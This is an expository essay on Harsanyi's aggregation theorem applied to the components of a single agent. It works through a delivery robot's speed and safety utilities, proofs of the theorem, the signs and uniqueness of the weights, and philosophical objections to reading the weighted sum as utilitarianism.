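# Harsanyi's aggregation theorem applied to the components of a single agent

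## Expected utility, components and agreement among them

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem relates the preferences of a group choosing under uncertainty to the preferences of its members. The economist John Harsanyi, who published it in 1955, had a society and its citizens in mind, but the mathematics applies just as well to one agent with several aims. For example, a delivery robot might value speed and safety, which often conflict because driving faster gets the robot to its destination sooner but makes it hit more things. If each aim by itself amounts to a coherent set of preferences, and the robot's overall preferences are also coherent, what can the overall preferences look like?

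Suppose a robot has two aims, speed and safety, each with its own utility function. By Harsanyi's theorem, if the robot is coherent and is indifferent between two options whenever both of its aims are, then its utility is a fixed multiple of the speed utility, plus a fixed multiple of the safety utility, plus a constant. The robot therefore can't put safety first and use speed only to break ties, nor can it attend to whichever aim is faring worse. This is a strong conclusion from premises that look mild, and whether they are mild depends on what "coherent", "utility" and "indifferent" mean.

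### Lotteries and the four axioms

An outcome describes everything about how things turn out that matters to the agent or its components. In *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, Hänni (2023) takes an outcome to be a complete history of the world. For the robot, four outcomes are enough, because the parcel arrives early or late and the robot either has a collision or doesn't. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. Driving fast might give a 95 per cent chance of "early, no collision" and a 5 per cent chance of "early, collision". A certain outcome is a lottery that gives that outcome probability 1. Two lotteries can be mixed by tossing a biased coin to decide which one to play, and the result is another lottery over the same outcomes.

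An agent's preferences rank lotteries. The agent is indifferent between two lotteries if it finds each at least as good as the other, and it prefers the first to the second if it finds the first at least as good as the second but not the reverse. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions on such a ranking, now usually stated as four, that are still the standard account of coherent choice under risk.

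*Completeness* requires that, of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one as good as the other. For example, the robot can always compare a fast route that carries a small risk with a slow route that carries no risk. How demanding this is depends on what a preference is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) contrasts two readings. If preferences merely record choices, completeness holds automatically, since the agent has to do something. If they are judgements about what is better, completeness can be doubted, because there may be no answer to whether two more people being literate is better or worse than two more people living to sixty.

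*Transitivity* requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. A buyer who compares cars A and B on speed, B and C on safety, and A and C on looks may violate it. The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump, in which someone who swaps A for B, B for C, and then C plus a small fee for A ends up with the original car and less money.

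*Continuity* requires that when one lottery ranks between a better one and a worse one, some mixture of the better and the worse is exactly as good as the middle one. A robot that would accept no chance of a collision, however small, for any gain in speed violates this. A person who says they would never risk death for ten dollars seems to violate it too, but the same person will accept a small risk of death by crossing a road to pick up a ten-dollar note.

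*Independence* requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. If the robot prefers the canal route to the high street, it must still prefer it when there is a 30 per cent chance that the customer cancels and the route doesn't matter. People violate this axiom in a way that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. In one version, with a hundred numbered tickets, one option pays 2,400 dollars on every ticket. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, 2,500 dollars on tickets 2 to 34, and 2,400 dollars on the rest. Many people take the sure payment. If tickets 35 to 100 are then changed to pay nothing under both options, many of the same people switch to the gamble. Independence rules out this switch because the change is the same for both options. Decision theorists still disagree about whether these people are making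 a mistake, and the same dispute arises wherever someone wants a whole to be fair to its parts.

### What a utility function records

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms exactly when there is a utility function behind them, in the following sense. One can attach a number $u(o)$ to each outcome $o$ so that the agent finds a lottery with probabilities $p$ at least as good as a lottery with probabilities $q$ if and only if

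$$\sum_o p(o)\,u(o) \;\ge\; \sum_o q(o)\,u(o).$$

The sums are the expected utilities of the two lotteries.

The proof constructs utilities from the agent's own indifferences. For the robot, the best outcome is "early, no collision", which gets utility 1, and the worst is "late, collision", which gets 0. By continuity, some mixture of these two is exactly as good as "late, no collision". If that mixture gives a 90 per cent chance of the best outcome, "late, no collision" gets utility 0.9. Similarly, if "early, collision" is as good as a mixture with a 10 per cent chance of the best outcome, it gets 0.1.

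Now take a lottery that gives each of these two middling outcomes a probability of one half. By independence and transitivity, the robot can replace each outcome with the equally good mixture of the best and worst outcomes. The result is a lottery between the best and the worst alone, in which the chance of the best is half of 0.9 plus half of 0.1, or 0.5. Every lottery can be reduced in this way to a single chance of the best outcome, which is the lottery's expected utility, and a larger chance is always better. The expectation formula therefore requires no extra assumption about the robot's attitude to risk. It follows from repeated substitution and the ordinary rules of probability, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) stress in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, whose derivation uses bananas and coconuts as the ends of the scale.

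Assigning 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst was arbitrary. With 5 and 1 instead, every utility $u$ would become $4u + 1$, and every comparison between lotteries would stay the same. In general, two utility functions describe the same preferences over lotteries exactly when one equals the other times a positive number plus a constant. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise differ in their zero and in the size of a degree, but the larger of two temperature gaps is the same on both scales. Squaring the robot's utilities keeps the four outcomes in order but changes how some lotteries compare. "Late, no collision" drops to 0.81 and "early, collision" to 0.01, so an even lottery between them has an expected utility of 0.41, while an even lottery between the best and worst outcomes still has 0.5. The squared utilities therefore imply that the robot prefers the second lottery, although it is indifferent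 between the two.

This freedom of scale matters when there are two utility functions, because the preferences don't determine how large one unit of speed utility is relative to one unit of safety utility. Multiplying the safety function by ten leaves the preferences it describes unchanged, but the unweighted sum of the two functions then ranks the outcomes differently.

Hänni points out that the theorem's condition is purely behavioural, so an agent can satisfy it without the internal structure of a utility maximiser or even a concept of utility. The robot may run on a lookup table, but if its choices over lotteries obey the axioms, a utility function describes them. Harsanyi's result is limited in the same way. It describes how the preferences of a whole relate to those of its parts, but does not show whether anything inside the agent performs an addition.

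### Components

A component is a part of an agent that one can describe as having preferences of its own. Writers also call components subagents, shards or objectives. The agent they make up is the whole, and it has preferences too. Saying that a component "prefers" something is shorthand for a ranking of lotteries that an observer ascribes to it, and does not imply that the component is a little person inside the agent.

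Jan Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, admits that he has no satisfactory account of when it is right to ascribe preferences at both levels. He instead counts a collection as an agent if treating it as one, with beliefs and goals, helps to predict it. An ant colony passes this test, but a crowd in a shopping mall fails because it is better predicted person by person. For Harsanyi's theorem to apply, both the parts and the whole must pass. The evidence that the parts pass varies considerably from case to case.

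The most familiar case is a person with competing desires. Someone who wants both to save money and to travel has two components, and it is fairly easy to work out what each would favour by asking what the person would choose if nothing else mattered. The answer is hypothetical, though, because nobody observes the person choosing on the basis of the wish to travel alone.

The reward signals in a reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards, are a much clearer case because the designer has written them down. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) models a procrastinator with one reward for work and another for play. Each signal gives a ranking of courses of action by the expected total of its own reward, with later rewards counting for less, so each has a utility function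 by construction.

The third case is the least settled. Shard theory is a research programme about how learned values form in brains and in trained networks. The reference page *Shard Theory* defines shards as computations in a biological or artificial neural network that particular situations activate and that then steer behaviour. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI of work by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The brain's reward centre responds, and the thoughts that led to that moment, such as "tell a joke", grow stronger. Over time, the person develops a shard that influences their decisions when they are around friends.

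The forum post *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* gives illustrative numbers for two shards in one agent. One favours eating doughnuts, the other favours being thin, and each has some bidding power to back actions. In a room with a doughnut, the powers are 10 to 1 in favour of eating. In a room with a mirror, they are 1 to 10. The author complained that shard theory offered no way to attach numbers to its concepts, so these figures are a proposal, not measurements. They may fit awkwardly with Harsanyi's theorem, because its weights stay the same in every situation, as Pitis notes, while the bidding powers change from room to room. Whether shards have utility functions at all is an empirical question.

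### Two kinds of agreement

Without a condition linking them, the whole agent's preferences could be unrelated to those of its components. Harsanyi's condition is Pareto indifference (named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto), under which the whole is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every component is. A stronger condition is Pareto preference, under which the whole finds one lottery at least as good as another whenever every component does. Pareto preference implies Pareto indifference because components that are all indifferent between two lotteries find each at least as good as the other, so the whole must too, and is therefore indifferent.

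The converse is false. The table gives the utilities of the robot's two components and of three possible robots that contain them. The speed component's utility depends only on arrival time, and the safety component's utility depends only on collisions.

| Outcome | Speed | Safety | Weighted robot | Hedging robot | Contrary robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, no collision | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
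| Late, no collision | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −1 |
| Early, collision | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −1 |
| Late, collision | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In one lottery, a fair coin decides between "early, no collision" and "late, collision". In a second, it decides between "early, collision" and "late, no collision", so exactly one thing goes wrong either way. Speed is indifferent between the lotteries because the parcel has an even chance of arriving early in both, and Safety is indifferent because the chance of a collision is one half in both. Pareto indifference therefore requires the robot to be indifferent too. The weighted robot meets this requirement, with an expected utility of 0.5 for each lottery. The hedging robot violates it, because it prefers the second lottery, with an expected utility of 0.6, to the first, with 0.5.

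The hedging robot is coherent, since it has a utility function and satisfies all four axioms. It dislikes the combination of a late parcel and a collision more than its two components can register, because each component considers only its own concern. Pareto indifference is thus a substantive restriction on the whole agent, beyond coherence, and an agent could have sensible reasons to violate it.

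The contrary robot satisfies Pareto indifference but violates Pareto preference. Its utility is minus the sum of its components' utilities, a case that Hänni uses to make the same point. When both components are indifferent between two options, each component's expected utility is the same for both, and so is the negative of their sum. But the robot reverses every preference its components share. Both prefer "early, no collision" to "late, collision", and the robot prefers the collision. Pareto indifference alone makes the whole's preferences depend only on its components' utilities, but doesn't determine whether the whole prefers what they both prefer or the opposite.

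A robot concerned with safety alone, which is not in the table, satisfies Pareto preference but gives no weight to speed. If two lotteries carry the same risk of a collision and one gets the parcel there sooner, the robot is indifferent between them. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, work with a strong Pareto axiom that rules this out. It adds to Pareto preference the requirement that if all members find one lottery at least as good as another, and at least one member strictly prefers it, the group strictly prefers it too.

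### From societies to single agents

By 1955, economists had largely given up the idea that social welfare is a sum of measurable individual utilities. They let the measure of welfare take whatever form suited a person's value judgements, provided it rose when someone gained and nobody lost. In a paper that year, Harsanyi used the theory of choice under uncertainty to argue for the sum again. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk count three separate arguments for adding up utilities in the paper, one of which is the aggregation theorem. The theorem requires social preferences to satisfy Pareto indifference, and a footnote suggests a stronger version of this condition.

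Researchers in artificial intelligence later took up the theorem, at first still treating people as the members. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), technical arguments that an AI system should aggregate the preferences of many people usually appeal to it. Other authors have applied it within a single person. Hänni's list of cases where it may apply includes countries, families and the European Union, but also a person who decides on behalf of their own future selves and a person who combines the verdicts of several moral theories. Pitis applies it to one individual's competing interests. Peitler and Schlag start from Harsanyi's theorem, add axioms that fix the weights, and use the result to assess the well-being of a person whose preferences at different times conflict.

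The algebra is the same in all these cases, but the reasons for accepting the premises differ. For a society, Pareto indifference expresses Harsanyi's moral view that the interests of a state should not count over and above those of its citizens. It is much less clear why a person should have no preferences beyond those of their parts. Hänni, who presents the theorem with some enthusiasm, thinks it likely that a human mind divided into subagents has preferences that belong to none of them. If so, the theorem does not apply to the case that makes it interesting here, and the premise needs a defence that Harsanyi did not have to give.

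The premises that need examining are that every component has preferences and these satisfy the four axioms, that the preferences of the whole satisfy them too, that the whole is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every component is, and that the components and the whole assign the same probabilities to the same outcomes. Pitis finds the last premise implicit in the theorem, since without it the components and the whole would not be ranking the same lotteries.

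## The theorem, its proof and a worked example

The delivery robot's four outcomes, A to D, are enough to show where Harsanyi's weighted sum comes from. Suppose an observer has worked out the robot's own utility for three of them from its choices.

| Outcome | Speed, $u_1$ | Safety, $u_2$ | Robot, $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: late, collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: early, collision | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C: late, no collision | 0 | 1 | 1 |
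| D: early, no collision | 1 | 1 | ? |

This robot prefers hitting something and arriving early to hitting nothing and arriving late. The expected-utility axioms alone don't constrain the missing utility of D. The robot could rank D slightly above B, far above B, or even below A, and still be coherent.

Pareto indifference removes this freedom. Let one fair coin decide between A and D, and another between B and C. As before, each component has the same chances with either coin and is indifferent, so the robot must be indifferent too:

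$$\tfrac12 U(A)+\tfrac12 U(D)=\tfrac12 U(B)+\tfrac12 U(C).$$

Doubling both sides and substituting the known values gives $U(D)=2+1-0=3$. The robot's four utilities are therefore 0, 2, 1 and 3, which are the values of $2u_1+u_2$.

The particular numbers did no work in this argument. For any robot with these two components, the same equation leads to

$$U(o)=U(A)+[U(B)-U(A)]\,u_1(o)+[U(C)-U(A)]\,u_2(o)$$

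for each of the four outcomes $o$. The weight on speed is what the robot gains from an early parcel when there is a collision anyway. By the equation, it must gain exactly the same from an early parcel when there is no collision. The robot can't award itself a bonus for getting both things right, or suffer an extra penalty for getting both wrong.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof for two people uses the same pair of coin gambles. In the first, both people do well or both do badly, while in the second exactly one of them does well. Each person has the same chances in both gambles and is therefore indifferent between them, so a whole that respects their indifference must be indifferent too, however their outcomes are correlated.

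No other comparison restricts the robot further. Two lotteries leave both components indifferent only if they give the same chance of an early parcel and the same chance of no collision. The only way to turn one such lottery into the other is to take the same amount of probability from each of B and C and add that amount to each of A and D, or the reverse. The equation above covers all such changes. It can also be used to test a proposed rule. A robot that scored every outcome by its worse-off component would have utilities 0, 0, 0 and 1, which violates the equation because the two sides would be ½ and 0.

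### The general statement

Let there be finitely many outcomes and $k$ components. (Infinite sets of outcomes, and agents that face only some of the possible lotteries, need separate treatment.) Suppose that

- each component's preferences over all lotteries on these outcomes satisfy the expected-utility axioms, so that a utility function $u_i$ represents them;
- the preferences of the whole satisfy the axioms too, with utility function $U$;
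- the whole is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every component is.

Then there are numbers $c, w_1,\dots,w_k$ such that, for every outcome $o$,

$$U(o)=c+w_1u_1(o)+\dots+w_ku_k(o).$$

The same formula holds for the expected utilities of lotteries, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations.

The converse also holds. If $U$ has this form and every component is indifferent between two lotteries, each term has the same expectation under both, and so does $U$. De Meyer and Mongin (1995) state the result as an equivalence in *A note on affine aggregation*. Someone who accepts the expected-utility axioms for the parts and the whole but rejects the weighted sum must therefore reject Pareto indifference.

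With a single component, the theorem gives $U=c+w_1u_1$, so the whole agent either shares the component's ranking, reverses it, or is indifferent to everything. Hänni points out that this case includes the familiar fact that two utility functions for the same preferences can differ only in scale and zero point.

The theorem concerns one fixed list of utility functions. As Coulhon and Mongin (1989) stress in *Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities*, it does not require the weights to stay the same when the list changes. Suppose an engineer retrains the robot so that scratches on the paint also lower its safety component's utility. If the premises still hold, there will again be weights, but they may be different. To get weights that carry over from one list to another, Coulhon and Mongin had to replace Pareto indifference with a stronger condition that compares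 the whole's preferences across lists.

### The proof

With more components and more outcomes, searching for the right pairs of coin flips by hand becomes impractical. Hänni gives a short geometric proof, adapted from one the economist Peter Hammond published in 1992, that finds these pairs automatically.

Each utility function $u$ can be written as a vector, a list of numbers with one entry per outcome. Speed becomes $(0,1,0,1)$. A lottery $p$ is also a vector, with probabilities as its entries. Its expected utility is the dot product $u\cdot p$, the sum of each utility times the matching probability. Two vectors are orthogonal if their dot product is zero. The proof also needs the constant vector $\mathbf 1=(1,1,\dots,1)$.

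Now consider all the vectors that one can build by adding multiples of $\mathbf 1,u_1,\dots,u_k$. Call this collection $S$. The theorem amounts to the claim that $U$ belongs to $S$. Whether or not it does, linear algebra allows one to split it in exactly one way as

$$U=s+r,$$

where $s$ is in $S$ and $r$ is orthogonal to everything in $S$. A lamp hanging over a table is a fair picture of this. The point on the table directly below the lamp corresponds to $s$, and the vertical gap corresponds to $r$. The vector $r$ is the part of the whole's utility that no weighted sum of the components can supply, and the aim is to show that it is zero.

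Take the uniform lottery $m$, which gives each of the $n$ outcomes probability $1/n$, and shift it slightly in the direction of $r$:

$$q=m+\varepsilon r.$$

The vector $q$ is still a lottery. Since $r$ is orthogonal to $\mathbf 1$, its entries add up to zero, so the entries of $q$ add up to one. Every entry of $m$ is positive, so no entry of $q$ is negative if $\varepsilon > 0$ is small enough.

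No component notices the shift. Because $r$ is orthogonal to each $u_i$,

$$u_i\cdot q=u_i\cdot m+\varepsilon\,(u_i\cdot r)=u_i\cdot m.$$

Every component is thus indifferent between $q$ and $m$, and by Pareto indifference so is the whole. Hence $U\cdot q=U\cdot m$, which means that $U\cdot r=0$. But $r$ is orthogonal to $s$, so

$$U\cdot r=(s+r)\cdot r=r\cdot r.$$

The last expression is the sum of the squares of the entries of $r$. It can be zero only if every entry is zero. So $r=0$ and $U=s$, which is a constant plus a weighted sum of the components' utilities.

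For the hedging robot, $r$ is not zero, because the robot dislikes the combination of a late parcel and a collision more than its components' utilities can account for. Its utilities for A to D are 0, 0.3, 0.9 and 1. The part in $S$ is $0.05+0.2u_1+0.8u_2$, with values 0.05, 0.25, 0.85 and 1.05, so the remainder is $r=(-0.05,\,0.05,\,0.05,\,-0.05)$. If we start with probability 1/4 on each outcome and take $\varepsilon=5$, the shift moves all the probability from A and D to B and C, which gives a coin flip between B and C. The components are indifferent between this coin flip and the uniform lottery, but the robot prefers the coin flip, which raises its expected utility from 0.55 to 0.6.

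### What each premise contributes

The proof uses Pareto indifference once, to infer that the whole is indifferent because the components are. It uses the expected-utility axioms only to write expected utility as a dot product. For the components, indifference between $q$ and $m$ then amounts to orthogonality to $r$, and for the whole, $U\cdot q=U\cdot m$ gives $U\cdot r=0$. The components and the whole must also agree on probabilities, because the same vector $q$ is used to calculate all their expected utilities. The whole must also have preferences about $q$, although $q$ may be a peculiar gamble that the agent never faces.

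Coulhon and Mongin's own proof separates these contributions more clearly. Each lottery gives each component an expected utility, so for the robot each lottery has a pair of numbers. Under Pareto indifference, lotteries with the same pair have the same value for the whole, so the whole's utility is some function $F$ of the pair. So far $F$ could have any shape. Because the components maximise expected utility, mixing two lotteries mixes their pairs in the same proportion. The attainable pairs therefore form a convex set, a region that contains the straight line between any two of its points, which for the robot is a square. Because the whole also maximises expected utility, the value of $F$ at a mixture is the corresponding mixture of its values. A function with this property on a convex set has a flat, though usually tilted, graph, and its slopes are the weights.

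If the whole doesn't satisfy the axioms, $F$ can be curved or bent. Suppose the robot ranks lotteries by the lower of its two components' expected utilities. This ranking satisfies completeness, transitivity, continuity and Pareto indifference. But it violates independence, which implies that a mixture of two equally good options is no better than either. B and C each score 0, while a coin flip between them scores ½. The ranking therefore depends only on the components' expected utilities, but no weighted sum of them represents it.

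### Harsanyi's own proof and its repair

Harsanyi stated the theorem correctly but did not quite prove it. According to Coulhon and Mongin, his 1955 argument "lacked definiteness", and the version in his 1977 book contains a mistake. Harsanyi considered how the function $F$ changes when all the components' utilities are multiplied by a negative number, but the resulting utilities may not be attainable. The robot's attainable pairs fill the square between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and the negative of a point inside that square lies outside it, where $F$ is undefined. Coulhon and Mongin repair the step by moving the zero point to the interior of the region and then extending $F$ beyond the region.

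A second problem bears more directly on agents with components. d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, report that Harsanyi tacitly relied on a further condition, Independent Prospects. It requires that for every individual there be two lotteries between which that individual has a preference and everyone else is indifferent. This is fairly natural for citizens with private concerns, but much less so for the parts of one agent, which may overlap. The robot might have a third component, Reputation, whose utility is $u_3=u_1+u_2$ because customers like parcels that are both prompt and undamaged. Whenever Speed and Safety are both indifferent between two lotteries, Reputation is too, so the condition fails and Harsanyi's argument would not cover this robot.

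The theorem does cover it, because the extra condition is unnecessary, as Domotor showed in 1979 and Kim Border in an unpublished paper of 1981. The orthogonality proof above does not use that condition. Other writers had meanwhile found the original argument unsatisfactory, and in 1983 Michael Resnik published what Coulhon and Mongin describe as an alleged counterexample. Peter Fishburn gave a new proof by induction in 1984. Border's *More on Harsanyi's Utilitarian Cardinal Welfare Theorem* (1985) gave a shorter one using a separating hyperplane, a flat surface that divides two convex sets. De Meyer and Mongin later found a compact geometric argument that requires only that the set of attainable utilities be convex, and that also determines the signs of the weights. Mandler's *Harsanyi's utilitarianism via linear programming* (2005) derived the result from an elementary optimisation problem.

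The proof by Peitler and Schlag is closest to the worked example. They arrange the components' utilities in a table with one column per outcome, plus a row of ones for the constant. If a column is a linear combination of the others, they set that outcome aside, and they repeat this until no such column is left. For the robot, this removes D, because column D equals column B plus column C minus column A. On the remaining outcomes, any utility function is a weighted sum of the components' utilities plus a constant. Pareto indifference then determines the utility of each outcome set aside, just as it determined that $U(D)=3$.

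### The signs of the weights

The theorem allows weights to be zero or negative. The contrary robot, with $U=-u_1-u_2$, meets every premise. Ruling it out requires a stronger link between the components and the whole.

Pareto preference is enough to exclude negative weights. In the worked example, the speed component ranks B above A and the safety component ranks them equally. Both therefore rank B at least as high as A, so the robot must too. Hence $U(B)-U(A)$, which is the weight on speed, can't be negative. Comparing C with A gives the same result for safety.

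Hänni gives an argument for the general case, in which components can overlap and there may be no comparison that isolates one of them. The vectors of the form $c\mathbf 1+w_1u_1+\dots+w_ku_k$ in which no $w_i$ is negative form a cone. If $U$ lay outside it, there would be a direction $v$ with $U\cdot v<0$ but $x\cdot v\ge 0$ for every $x$ in the cone. The cone contains both $\mathbf 1$ and $-\mathbf 1$, so $v$ must be orthogonal to $\mathbf 1$, and shifting the uniform lottery slightly along $v$ would give another lottery. The shift would make the whole worse off without making any component worse off, which contradicts Pareto preference, so $U$ lies in the cone.

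Positive weights for all components require the strong Pareto axiom. Under this axiom, the whole must also strictly prefer one lottery to another if some component strictly prefers it and no component finds it worse. In *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Pivato follows a 1991 chapter by the economist John Weymark and combines these results into one theorem that shows how they build on each other.

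Weymark also asked what happens if one drops the requirement about indifference and keeps only strict preferences. Under weak Pareto, the whole must strictly prefer one lottery to another if every component does. Strict Pareto is only the second half of the strong axiom. De Meyer and Mongin obtain the following results for all five conditions, and they agree with Weymark on weak and strong Pareto.

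| Condition linking whole and components | Weights that must exist | Further requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | Any sign | None |
| Pareto preference | None negative | None |
| Strong Pareto | All positive | None |
| Weak Pareto | None negative, at least one positive | Minimum agreement |
| Strict Pareto | All positive | Minimum agreement |

Minimum agreement means that there are two lotteries, one of which every component strictly prefers to the other. De Meyer and Mongin show by example why the results in the last two rows require it. Suppose the robot has a speed component and a dawdling component with opposite preferences, so neither can gain without the other losing. Weak and strict Pareto then never apply, which allows the robot to care only about collisions, to which both components are indifferent. Its utility is then not a weighted sum of theirs. This case is realistic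 for agents whose components conflict, and only Pareto indifference, or a condition that implies it, rules it out.

Weak Pareto also imposes no constraint when one component is indifferent between all options, because the components then never share a strict preference. The robot could then satisfy both weak Pareto and Pareto indifference while giving its speed component a negative weight. Strong Pareto would forbid this, because it applies whenever at least one component strictly prefers an option and none prefers the alternative.

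Where minimum agreement holds, weak Pareto implies Pareto indifference for a whole that maximises expected utility. In the hedging robot, both components are indifferent between the A–D coin and the B–C coin, but the robot prefers the B–C coin. Both components also prefer D to A. We can therefore replace the A–D coin with outcome D in 5 per cent of cases, and the B–C coin with outcome A in 5 per cent of cases. Each component now has an expected utility of 0.525 from the first gamble and 0.475 from the second, so it strictly prefers the first. The robot gets 0.525 from the first and 0.57 from the second, so it still prefers the second, which violates weak Pareto. The same construction works for any whole that maximises expected utility and violates Pareto indifference, provided there is some pair of lotteries of which all its components strictly prefer the same one.

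### When the weights are unique

For the robot with only Speed and Safety, the weights 2 and 1 are the only ones that fit. Once Reputation joins them, with $u_3=u_1+u_2$, many other sets fit equally well, since for any number $t$

$$2u_1+u_2=(2-t)\,u_1+(1-t)\,u_2+t\,u_3.$$

These formulas all describe the same robot, even though Reputation has no weight when $t=0$, Safety has no weight when $t=1$, and Safety has a weight of $-1$ when $t=2$.

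The weights are unique if and only if no component's utility function is an affine combination of the others', meaning a constant plus a weighted sum of them. Coulhon and Mongin prove that this is equivalent to Independent Prospects, the condition that Harsanyi had tacitly assumed. Their proof applies the theorem to one of the components. Suppose there is no pair of lotteries on which Reputation alone has a preference. Then Reputation is indifferent whenever all the others are. This is Pareto indifference with Reputation in the role of the whole, so by Harsanyi's theorem its utility is an affine combination of the others'. The theorem itself can be proved without Independent Prospects, which is needed only for the weights to be unique. Amarante (2017), in *Uniqueness of the weights in Harsanyi-type theorems*, derives a necessary and sufficient condition for uniqueness from more abstract results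 on when a linear function has only one extension to a larger space.

The weights are unique only once the scale of each utility function is fixed, because doubling $U$ doubles every weight and doubling $u_1$ halves $w_1$.

Overlap also makes the sign of a weight harder to interpret. In 1989 Coulhon and Mongin held that, when components overlap, even the strong Pareto axiom might leave some weight zero or negative in every formula that fits. De Meyer and Mongin later proved that, contrary to this, at least one set of entirely positive weights always exists under strong Pareto. For the robot with Reputation, $t=\tfrac12$ gives one such set, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, but other sets that fit include zero or negative weights. A negative weight in a formula that fits an agent's behaviour therefore does not prove that the agent acts against one of its components. One would first have to check that the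 components are independent.

Coulhon and Mongin consider a partial remedy: keeping a largest possible set of independent components and giving the rest weight zero. For the robot, one could keep any two of the three components. They mention the defence that the choice of set doesn't matter because each contains the same information, but find it "slippery". Nothing in the algebra makes Speed and Safety basic and Reputation derived, though they may look that way.

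The theorem also becomes uninformative if there are too many independent components. With four outcomes there can be at most three. If there are three, they are never all indifferent between two different lotteries, so Pareto indifference is satisfied trivially and every utility function is a weighted sum of theirs. Suppose we add to Speed and Safety a third component that values only avoiding the worst outcome, with utilities $(0,1,1,1)$. The hedging robot's utility function, which could not be a weighted sum of Speed and Safety, is a weighted sum of all three, with weights 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The theorem therefore restricts an agent only to the extent that its components are few and simple compared with the outcomes it faces.

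### Approximate agreement

Real agents are unlikely to satisfy Pareto indifference exactly, so the theorem is of little use outside mathematics unless it holds approximately under small violations. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) shows that it does. Suppose that whenever every component finds one lottery at least as good as another, the whole agent either agrees or finds it worse by at most $\epsilon$, measured in units of $U$. Then some weighted sum of the components' utilities, with nonnegative weights and an added constant, differs from $U$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ on every lottery.

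For the hedging robot the bound is exact. Its largest violation is the 0.1 by which it prefers the B–C coin to the A–D coin, and its utilities lie within 0.05 of $0.05+0.2u_1+0.8u_2$, the same weighted sum found in the orthogonality proof. Predictions of the robot's choices from that sum would be wrong only when the utilities of two options, on a scale from 0 to 1, were within 0.1 of each other.

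Such a bound is more informative the smaller $\epsilon$ is relative to the range of $U$. Once $\epsilon$ reaches that range, a constant with zero weight on every component satisfies the bound. Nascimento relaxes only the Pareto condition. The theorem still assumes that the components and the whole maximise expected utility exactly, so it does not establish the bound for an agent that satisfies independence only roughly.

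## How far the weights and the components are determined

The robot whose outcomes A to D have utilities 0, 2, 1 and 3 puts a weight of 2 on speed and 1 on safety. The weight on speed depends on the speed component's scale, which was arbitrarily set at 0 to 1, so the weights don't show that speed matters to the robot twice as much as safety. On a scale of 0 to 10, the same robot's utility would be $0.2u_1+u_2$, and safety would have the larger weight.

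### Weights and scales

Rescaling a component doesn't change the product of its weight and a difference in its utility. For speed, the product $w_1[u_1(B)-u_1(A)]$ is 2 on either scale, because it equals $U(B)-U(A)$, the robot's own gain from an early parcel. The corresponding gain from avoiding a collision is 1. The robot's choices reflect the ratio of these gains. It would accept the certainty of a collision for any increase of more than 50 percentage points in the chance of arriving early.

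So an early parcel matters twice as much to this robot as avoiding a collision, but comparing a different pair of changes can give a different answer. Suppose that in another outcome, E, the parcel arrives early but the robot injures someone, and the safety component gives E a utility of −9. With the same weights, avoiding an injury is worth 10 to the robot, five times as much as an early parcel. Whether the robot "cares more" about speed or safety therefore depends on the amounts of speed and safety being compared.

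The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to an AI acting for many people. It fixes one utility function for each person before adding the functions together.

### Whether anything is being added

Harsanyi thought his theorem gave a new argument for utilitarianism, the view that the goodness of a situation is the sum of people's welfare. The economist Amartya Sen replied that the theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such", only linearity. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin 2015) distinguishes Sen's objection from a related one by John Weymark.

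Sen objects that the utilities in the theorem are numbers for predicting choices between lotteries. If a person's utility for some outcome is 0.9, they would accept a 90 per cent chance of the best outcome in its place. But the outcome need not give them 90 per cent as much welfare as the best one, since they may simply dislike risk. Adding these utilities across people is therefore not necessarily adding up their welfare.

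Weymark's objection is that the preferences don't even force anyone to use these numbers. Any increasing transformation of expected utility ranks the lotteries in the same order. For the robot, let $v_1$, $v_2$ and $V$ be the exponentials of the expected utilities of speed, safety and the whole. Since the exponential of a sum is a product,

$$V(p)=v_1(p)^2\,v_2(p)$$

for every lottery $p$. The robot's preferences now take the form of a product, and the two formulas predict exactly the same choices. Whether the formula contains a plus sign depends on how the observer chose to number the preferences.

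Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, defends the usual utility functions because they preserve information about attitudes to risk. D'Aspremont and Mongin later qualified this by noting that a person's attitude to risk can be recovered from any utility function representing their preferences over lotteries, though the standard measure of risk aversion gives the same result directly only for functions that rank lotteries by expected utility. This is a good reason to prefer such functions for some purposes, but it doesn't make them a measure of welfare, as Mongin admits. He finds no logical link between these utilities and the intensity of a preference, and judges the experimental evidence largely unfavourable to an empirical one.

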